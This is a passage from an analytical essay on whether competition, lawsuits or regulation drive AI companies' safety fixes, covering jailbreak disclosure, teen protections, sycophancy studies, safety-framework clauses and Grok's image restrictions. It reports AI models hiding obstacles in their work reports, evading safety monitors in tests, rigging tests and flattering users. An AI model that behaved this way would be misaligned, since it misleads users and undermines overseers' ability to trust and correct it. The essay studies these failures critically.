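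However, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots the raw data from this study and shows that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those that researchers had reported only to the vendor. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. If so, publicity can speed up each repair even though public flaws take longer to fix on average.

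(The post goes on to estimate that private disclosure lengthens the wait by about 35%. This is doubtful. In the kind of regression it uses, a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch, and the post reads it as a slower one.)

The same mistake is possible in AI. A company may quickly and quietly fix its most dangerous faults and leave the ones that people complain about on social media for later. Someone who compared how fast the two groups were fixed would wrongly conclude that complaints slow companies down.

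Jo also found that patches came about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public on the bug-hunting programs' normal schedule, ten times the effect of removing one competitor. But part of this difference may come from fast patches causing early disclosure, because one of the programs, Google's Project Zero, publishes a flaw once a patch is out or after 90 days.

When a rival publicizes a flaw, it is hard to separate the effect of competition from that of publicity. In March 2017, after Google had published a second unpatched flaw in Microsoft's software within a short time, Schneier (2017), in *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability*, wrote that the threat of publication makes vendors patch. But he also wondered how much competitive pressure Google's team was under to find embarrassing flaws in other companies' products. If Microsoft hurried after that, publicity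 and competition could both be reasons. The same problem will arise with AI companies, which now test each other's models and publish the results.

Software vendors also respond faster to vulnerabilities when they are under legislative pressure, according to *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (2012). Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues analysed patches using data from the US government's vulnerability database and vendors' websites, and concluded that suitable regulation could push vendors toward better security. A pending bill is therefore a serious alternative to competition as the explanation for a fix, even if the bill never becomes law.

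### Faults that customers rarely see

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so AI models can share flaws too. In principle, we could repeat the 2010 test by checking whether a company blocks a jailbreak faster when the jailbreak also works on its rivals' models.

The data needed to tell whether competition caused a fix don't exist, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But researchers have to apply, get accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything they find, even after the company has fixed it. It isn't clear whether they may tell a second company whose model has the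 same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify every affected company and publish how long each one takes to fix a jailbreak.

The secrecy also weakens competition itself. Customers can't punish the slower of two companies if nobody may tell them that either had a problem.

Most AI companies are even less open. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed 264 AI vendors' policies on accepting reports of security flaws. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for such reports, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that make their own models, 48% mentioned AI.

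The researchers also counted which AI problems the policies accept and which they exclude:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
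| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

The faults at the top of the table expose a paying customer's data or let someone copy the vendor's model. Jailbreaks and harmful output, which can hurt people who have never used the product, are further down. We would expect roughly this order if companies respond more to their customers and their own losses than to outsiders.

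Hallucination doesn't fit the pattern, because it constantly annoys customers but only one policy accepts reports of it. Ease of repair explains this row better. A programmer can close a hole in an access system, but OpenAI argues that model problems aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. Google gives both kinds of reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which leaves out what the user might do with the answer. It also says that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

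The counts are small, and companies can fix flaws that their policies don't cover. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched prompt injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention AI. A company may also handle jailbreaks through internal testing or a private program. Still, misinformation, toxicity and discrimination make up 41% of the publicly reported incidents in the study, and only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content.

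When companies change their policies around the same time, it is easy to mistake a common cause for competition. Seven companies changed their policies on AI flaws in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. They may have been copying each other, or they may have been responding to the same events. ChatGPT had made AI flaws a popular topic, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run flaw-reporting programs for many vendors, added AI flaws to their lists. A burst of similar changes is weak evidence for competition unless the order of the changes, or something the companies said, connects one to another.

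Promises to the government haven't closed the gap either. In 2023 a group of AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to reward people who report unsafe model behaviour. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen copy, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores may partly reflect companies' reluctance to describe their security in public. Few customers would notice weak protection before a theft.

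In a smaller check in February 2024, the companies received test reports and handled those about ordinary security flaws much better than those about faults in a model's behaviour. A company that listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17 out of 20, which would have put it in the top five. Every company's press contact, by contrast, took only minutes to find, so the companies are clearly able to set up an inbox when they have a commercial reason to.

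The best comparison is between two of Anthropic's channels for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic requires secrecy from people who report biological jailbreaks. But anyone can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and they can warn other companies and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the cyber channel after the US government reportedly had the model suspended over its cyber abilities.

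Anthropic has the same rivals in cybersecurity and biology, so competition in general can't easily explain why it treats the two areas differently. The nature of the risks might, because a method for attacking software loses much of its value once companies have patched the software, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. That could justify more secrecy about biology. It doesn't explain why Anthropic opened the cyber channel when it did, but government pressure does.

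### Protections for teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Over the next fifteen months, Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta all added protections for teenagers. Character.AI introduced activity reports for parents in March 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls in September, and Meta previewed its own in October. Judging by these dates alone, the companies would seem to have been competing to offer better protections.

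The picture changes when we add lawsuits and official inquiries.

| Date | Lawsuits, inquiries and other outside pressure | Changes by the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new limits for users under 18 |
| 9–12 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an inquiry | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
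| 25 March 2025 | | Character.AI introduces activity reports for parents |
| 14–29 August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats with children; Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry; 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | Meta trains its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI promises parental controls |
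| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including all three, to answer questions about chatbots and children | |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13–17 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | Meta previews parental controls for its AI characters |
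| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Meta is about to face a child safety trial in New Mexico | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters |

OpenAI's parental controls are the clearest case. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued, five months after Character.AI introduced its reports for parents, and released them 34 days later. This timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the lawsuit more than to Character.AI.

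Meta changed its chatbots' training 15 days after the Reuters report. It called the changes temporary, which fits a company reacting to a scandal. Character.AI had announced its model for teenagers more than eight months earlier.

Character.AI's most drastic step was ending open-ended chat for minors. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, and described the step as more conservative than what its peers were doing. Since it was going further than its rivals, it wasn't catching up with them. It may have hoped to gain an advantage with parents, but it was also giving up its teenage users.

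These dates don't show when the work began. Character.AI can't have trained a new model in the three days after the Texas families sued. It could have started the work after Garcia's lawsuit seven weeks earlier, or before any lawsuit, and the Texas lawsuit may only have hurried the announcement. Lawyers also often contact a company before they sue, so the company may start responding before the lawsuit is filed.

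The best candidate for a fix caused by competition is Meta's decision in January 2026 to shut teenagers out of its AI characters. Character.AI had announced a similar step about three months earlier, and its example may have made Meta's decision easier to defend. But the trial in New Mexico was only days away, so Meta may have been responding to that instead.

To separate the two explanations, we would want a company with a similar product and many young users that nobody had sued or investigated. If it had copied Character.AI anyway, that would be evidence that competition mattered. Such a company is hard to find because the FTC's order also covered Google's parent company, Snap and xAI, so all the obvious followers came under pressure at about the same time.

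Pressure from courts and officials explains the timing of these protections much better than competition does. Although the people harmed were users, whom the market should protect better than it protects strangers, a teenager who enjoys talking to a chatbot is unlikely to quit over too few limits, and parents often don't know what their children are using.

### Evidence that would count for competition

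No single observation can prove that competition caused a fix. A short gap between two companies' announcements is among the weakest evidence, and the following would be stronger.

1. A record from inside the company, written before the fix, gives a rival's product as a reason for it. Emails and testimony that come out in lawsuits are the best source. A chief executive's later recollection is worth less, and a public statement that cites regulators, as Character.AI's did, counts against competition.

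2. Customers left for a product that didn't have the fault, and the company knew this before it acted. Cancellations alone show only that people were angry. For the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 episodes, neither company has published figures that would settle this.

3. The company broke its normal schedule after a rival's release, for example by bringing a launch forward or by repairing a model already on sale.

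4. The company was quicker to fix faults that a rival had already solved than equally serious and equally difficult faults that every company still had. This is the closest AI equivalent of the shared-flaw test, and it needs a public record of when each company learned of a fault and when it fixed it.

5. Other companies that had the same rival, but no lawsuit, inquiry or scandal of their own, made the same change at about the same time.

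6. The fix went beyond what a court, regulator or new law demanded and matched what the rival offered. If several companies all stop at the legal minimum, the law is the more likely cause.

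## When customers and rivals weaken safeguards

Competition can also make a product less safe. Customers may prefer the less safe version, and a company that watches its rivals may decide that a precaution costs too much or achieves too little. The best evidence about customers concerns sycophancy, because several research teams have let people use more and less flattering versions of the same model and recorded which they liked.

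### How much flattery people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to treat the user's behavior as justified and others to treat it as unjustified. People who got the supportive version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

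These figures probably overstate what a company would lose by making its model even-handed, because the alternative tested was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, which few companies would want to sell. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected from random choices. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging one were more likely to cite its objective advice.

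In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of a neutral one did. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A customer is unlikely to trace such a small change to a chatbot, so the company may never hear a complaint about it.

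In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had two hundred people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, another was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two had different levels of added sycophancy. On five-point scales, users rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). But in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default.

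The participants never saw that test, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two. Still, a company that relied on user ratings would have picked the less reliable model.

The same experiment suggests that demand for flattery has a limit. Users rated the two extra-sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar with 1,500 participants, who made decisions about matters such as investments and gifts to strangers. Participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

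Conlon and Schwardmann are the most optimistic of these researchers. They sent standard requests for advice to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found that every model favored the user's side, but sycophancy hadn't increased since 2024. Even the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, apparently because it still contained useful information. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

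These results fit together if people like a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, and less after that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be near that point. If so, customers would punish a company that made its model far more agreeable, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. They would also punish a company that made its model much franker than its rivals'.

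The level of flattery that users like most may not be the best for them, and it doesn't reflect the interests of the people they quarrel with. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write to the other person in an imagined dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

### GPT-4o's return

OpenAI faced this problem when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested that the new model felt cold or that they had lost a companion. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

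By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but within days customers persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back. This took about as long as the emergency repairs in April, which had reduced sycophancy.

Some protesters had reasons other than flattery for wanting GPT-4o back. They preferred its writing style or had built their working habits around it, and OpenAI had removed it without warning. GPT-5 also remained the default, so most users kept the improvement. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although by then people had to pay for access. A small but very attached group seems to have been enough to reverse the original withdrawal. How quickly a company responds to complaints is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know what the customers asked for.

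### Clauses that refer to competitors

A rival's weak safeguards can lead a developer to weaken its own, even if the rival takes none of its customers. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's chatbot, the developer may reason that refusing to help achieves little. Risk analysts call the danger a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk. Most industries don't measure a product's added risk against competitors' products. An airline, for example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that another airline has had more fatal crashes.

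*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks as of October 2025. At least six of these referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only by implication.

| Company | How its framework treated other models in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
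| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival had a dangerous model without comparable ones, if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google DeepMind | It might reduce security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
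| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic and OpenAI would have to decide to lower a safeguard, but Meta's might be lowered without a decision. Read literally, Meta's rule means that if two models can each make the same attack possible, neither reaches the threshold, because neither is essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

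Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The company broadened the exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind introduced its own version in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks as a success for the race to the top. By the same reasoning, the spread of these exceptions would be a failure for it, but the dates don't prove copying in either case.

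The idea behind the clauses is reasonable. A safeguard that attackers can easily avoid by using another product may protect very few people, and it still costs money and annoys legitimate users. But a company can rarely check whether this is true of its own safeguards.

A developer first has to know that its rival's model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, even though it could test the model as much as it liked. A developer assessing a rival's model may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

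The company also has to know that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and trying out a model may not reveal all of them. For example, outsiders can't easily see what a company did before it released the model. According to Williams and colleagues, companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. Companies also have an obvious motive to judge their own safeguards more favorably than a competitor's.

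Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show that lowering a safeguard is harmless. An attacker may not know which model is the most permissive, or may already be using the better-known one. He might also combine two models with different strengths. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, each additional company that drops its safeguards exposes more patients to such advice. The argument for lowering safeguards is weakest for models that might escape human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, there is nearly a 2% chance that at least one does.

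Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible company could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow the weakening of safeguards. But if several companies made the same promise, each could keep its safeguards just stronger than those of the company below it, and all of them would still end up with weaker safeguards than they started with.

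### What Anthropic changed about pausing

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it begins with weaker requirements for future models and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Anthropic also dropped its general commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It now promises to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios reported at the time, and it judges for itself whether it has that lead.

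Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. The policy change mostly affects future models. For example, the old policy required security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a sufficiently capable model. The new policy makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

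Besides its fear of falling behind less careful developers, Anthropic gave two practical reasons: governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and one company may be unable to build some of the strongest protections alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

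According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have to add very expensive safeguards or even stop. A strict commitment can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest.

To compensate, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for continuing. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

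GovAI's two analysts reacted badly to the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the commitment to pause and then used the exception for when rivals were careless, it would have had a reason to claim that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

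Their remaining worries are serious, however. A pause by a leading developer would have been a more credible warning than a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but carries on. Anthropic also largely evaluates itself. Because many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, they could treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

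This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behavior as a reason. The company may prefer to blame its rivals rather than its own ambition, but its policy, as written, now depends on what they do.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

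The panel included several prominent critics of the industry and worked largely from public documents. But GovAI, which has a more favorable view of Anthropic's new policy, agrees with the panel about what happened to Anthropic's pause commitment. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their clauses about competitors a year before Anthropic's 2026 change, so the finding doesn't show that the other three were following Anthropic.

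### Claude's rise in the App Store

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by cutting its use of Claude and labeling the company a supply chain risk, Axios reported. In almost the same week, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, the strongest evidence that customers can reward restraint.

So the market doesn't always punish a company for accepting limits. But a download chart doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or paid, and Anthropic had lost a very large customer.

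Anthropic's restraint also helped its reputation more than it helped outsiders. Hours after the Pentagon's decision, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans.

The new users also arrived about a week after Anthropic loosened its policy on pausing, which apparently didn't put them off. A company can evidently gain a reputation for caution while weakening its less visible commitments.

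### Why more competitors can mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) try to explain why companies that fear a catastrophe might still race toward it. They model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They assume that being first is extremely valuable and that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves a company's chance of winning, while more safety reduces the chance of what they call "doom", which hurts every company, whichever one caused it.

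With more companies in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

A toy model with invented rules shows how adding competitors can make disaster more likely. Suppose each company splits its budget between speed and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its budget that went to safety. An unsafe win is a disaster and is worth nothing to the winner. With two equal companies, each does best by spending a third of its budget on speed, so the chance of disaster is 33%. With three companies, both figures rise to 40%, and with ten, to about 47%.

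This is because the benefit of extra speed grows with the number of rivals, while the loss of safety stays the same. If one of two companies becomes 10% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 5% (from 50% to 52.4%), because its speed was half of the total. If one of ten companies does the same, its chance rises by about 9%.

In the full model, when there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it.

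Giving every company more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. The same cutoff determines whether it also makes AGI safer. With few companies it does, because they can use the extra resources to increase both speed and safety, but with many companies it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers.

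One result supports Anthropic's original hopes. If a company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, because they can keep up at a lower speed. In the simplified version with two companies, if one cuts its spending on speed from 33% to 20% of its budget, the other does best by cutting its own to 29%. But the rival has to believe the commitment. Even GovAI's analysts didn't expect Anthropic to keep its original promise to pause, so few rivals would have slowed down because of it. The new version lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, which gives them even less reason to slow down.

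The economists' model of the race for AGI relies heavily on the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources, which isn't always true. When Anthropic got Claude to rig tests less often, Claude became both more honest and more useful to programmers. The model also leaves out the mechanism Adler described, because it has no customers who would switch to a safer product during the race. That omission is reasonable for a catastrophe that happens once, but much less so for faults that customers meet every day.

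### Rinehart's case for competition

Rinehart starts from those everyday faults. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that puts another model through realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other bad behavior. A second AI then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the benefit is that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". This means researchers can make a change, see whether the score improves and try again, much as they do with a model's coding ability.

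Misalignment on Petri's tests fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all making progress. Rinehart credits the pressure to release new models, because frequent releases require fast ways to find and remove faults. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In this view, stopping also means giving up the knowledge that would have made the next step safer.

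The improvement is good news, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of competition. Rinehart himself calls xAI "a different story altogether", even though it faced the same competitors as the other three. A lower score can also result partly from models learning to recognize a test. Rinehart admits that the trend may not continue as models become more powerful, and that nobody knows whether this process can keep up with them.

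Rinehart's argument and the economists' model fit different harms. His works best for faults that a company can provoke easily, measure repeatedly and survive, such as lying about finished work or rigging tests, especially if they also make the product worse. The economists' model is more convincing for a loss of control or an engineered pandemic, where one mistake may be too many and the company that took the risk bears only a small part of the damage. Companies can measure sycophancy fairly easily, but if customers like the current amount, even a good test gives companies little reason to reduce it.

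### Limits agreed between rivals

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, companies could agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each pause, race at full speed or do anything in between. Once the leader's AI is too advanced for safety research to handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two equally advanced companies can sustain a joint pause if AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, but they race once the gap passes a certain size. They may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if the companies made it early.

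For two companies to slow down together, each would also need to know how advanced the other's AI is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a two-company model in which hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. The same problem makes the clauses about competitors difficult to apply.

Competing developers could agree to be bound by the same if-then rule that a safety framework uses, so that if one company had to stop at a limit, the others would have to stop there too. This would address Anthropic's main reason for softening its promise to pause, provided that every relevant developer joined and someone could check that they complied.

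## Adopting a fix versus adopting it everywhere

Even if every developer agreed to use a safeguard, some of their products could still lack it. Coverage is the share of a company's models, products or users that a fix reaches. Adler's adoption problem was mainly about companies that hadn't adopted a practice at all, but gaps in coverage at companies that have adopted it can matter just as much.

### Where a company puts the fix

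A fix that a company trains into a model is present wherever that model runs, but it doesn't change older models. When OpenAI let subscribers return to GPT-4o in August 2025, those who switched back lost the benefit of GPT-5's training against flattery. A filter on the company's servers can check requests to several models, including requests that arrive through the API (the application programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model). But it can't check requests to a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

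A line in a system prompt covers only the apps that use that prompt. An optional setting covers only the people who turn it on, so parental controls do not protect a teenager whose parents have never heard of them. A safeguard built for the public product may not apply to the company's own staff, who often use the newest models before anyone else.

### Grok's image restrictions

In the first days of January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did, even with pictures of children. Musk's companies restricted the tool twice within a week.

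The first restriction appeared between Thursday 8 January and Friday 9 January. Grok's account on X told non-paying users who asked for a picture that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority of users could no longer use the feature. But CNN's Gold, in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, reported that the limit applied to only one way of reaching Grok. Anyone could still press an "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and Grok's separate website and app still made images for free. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported that people without a subscription could still use the app.

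Anyone who believed Grok's reply would have thought the restriction covered every free user. It did almost nothing to stop someone determined to undress a stranger's photo, because free users could easily switch to another free route and paying subscribers could still use the restricted feature. Fortune noted that subscribers would in theory be easier to identify, since X has their credit card details. That might deter some of them, but it does little to help a woman whose altered picture is already online.

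The second restriction came on Wednesday 14 January, when X's safety team announced that the Grok account would no longer let anyone, paying or not, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this applied in every country. But X blocked newly generated images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal. TechSpot reported that these places included the UK.

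| Way of using Grok | After the first restriction | After the second, as X announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the Grok account in a public reply | Paying subscribers only | Nobody may edit real people into revealing clothing; X blocks new images of this kind where they are illegal |
| Editing on X's desktop site, or by a long press on a picture in X's app | Open to everyone | Unclear for editing, because the rule names only the Grok account; X blocks new images where they are illegal |
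| Grok's separate app and website | Open to everyone | Outside both rules, which concern Grok on X |

The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested people could still use Grok on X to undress people in existing pictures. Musk had meanwhile invited his followers to try to break Grok's image moderation, which can reveal individual failures but not how common they are. To measure coverage, a tester would send the same requests through every route in the table, from free and paid accounts in several countries, and publish how many succeeded. Repeating the test a month later would show whether X had closed the remaining routes or only the ones journalists had named.

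Grok's customers made the requests, but the people harmed were others. xAI had little to gain from its customers by refusing them, which may help explain why the first restriction was so narrow.

### A fix that came with one app

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model runs into an obstacle and doesn't mention it. Suppose someone asks for a sales report based on three files, one of which is missing. A deceptive agent writes the report from the other two and presents it as complete, where an honest one would say that a file is missing.

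According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

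This is a useful stopgap for Codex, but OpenAI also offers these models in ChatGPT Work and through the API. It can write similar instructions for ChatGPT Work at any time. The API is harder, because outside programmers who build products on it normally write their own prompts. A small company that makes an agent for accountants gets a model that tends to leave things out, but doesn't get the Codex instructions, so it would have to write its own. The accountants may not know which model they are using.

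A programmer is also more likely than most people to notice a missing file, because the program may fail when it runs. An accountant who gets a tidy report has less reason to check. So the fault could easily do more damage in the uses the fix doesn't cover. Training the habit out of the next model would cover those uses too.

Monitoring could cover some of the rest in the meantime. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it began to monitor for misaligned behavior whenever an outside customer's copy of the model used tools, such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this takes a significant amount of computing power, which is one reason companies don't monitor everything. Such a system covers far more products than a prompt in Codex, but it doesn't always work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told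 it to, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests. A monitor designed to detect sabotage may also fail to flag a report that leaves out one sentence.

OpenAI has since extended its internal monitoring to reinforcement learning runs that it had not covered before.

### Leaving a model out on purpose

Partial coverage can also be a sensible choice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025, but only Opus 4 came with the company's stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use in developing biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4, the weaker model, didn't need them.

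The protections covered half of the models in that release, but they covered every model on which the fault could do serious harm, provided that Anthropic was right about Sonnet 4. Counting only those models is better, because a filter on a harmless model still costs money and blocks some biology students. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it rerouted requests blocked by Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8.

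This makes coverage depend on judgments about capability, which are unreliable. Someone whom Opus 4 refuses can ask Sonnet 4 the same question. If the company has underestimated what Sonnet 4 can do, the stricter filter on Opus 4 protects nobody from that person. A company that leaves a model out of a fix should therefore publish the tests that justify doing so. xAI couldn't have defended its first restriction on Grok this way, because it left the same image tool available through another button.

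### From a released patch to a patched computer

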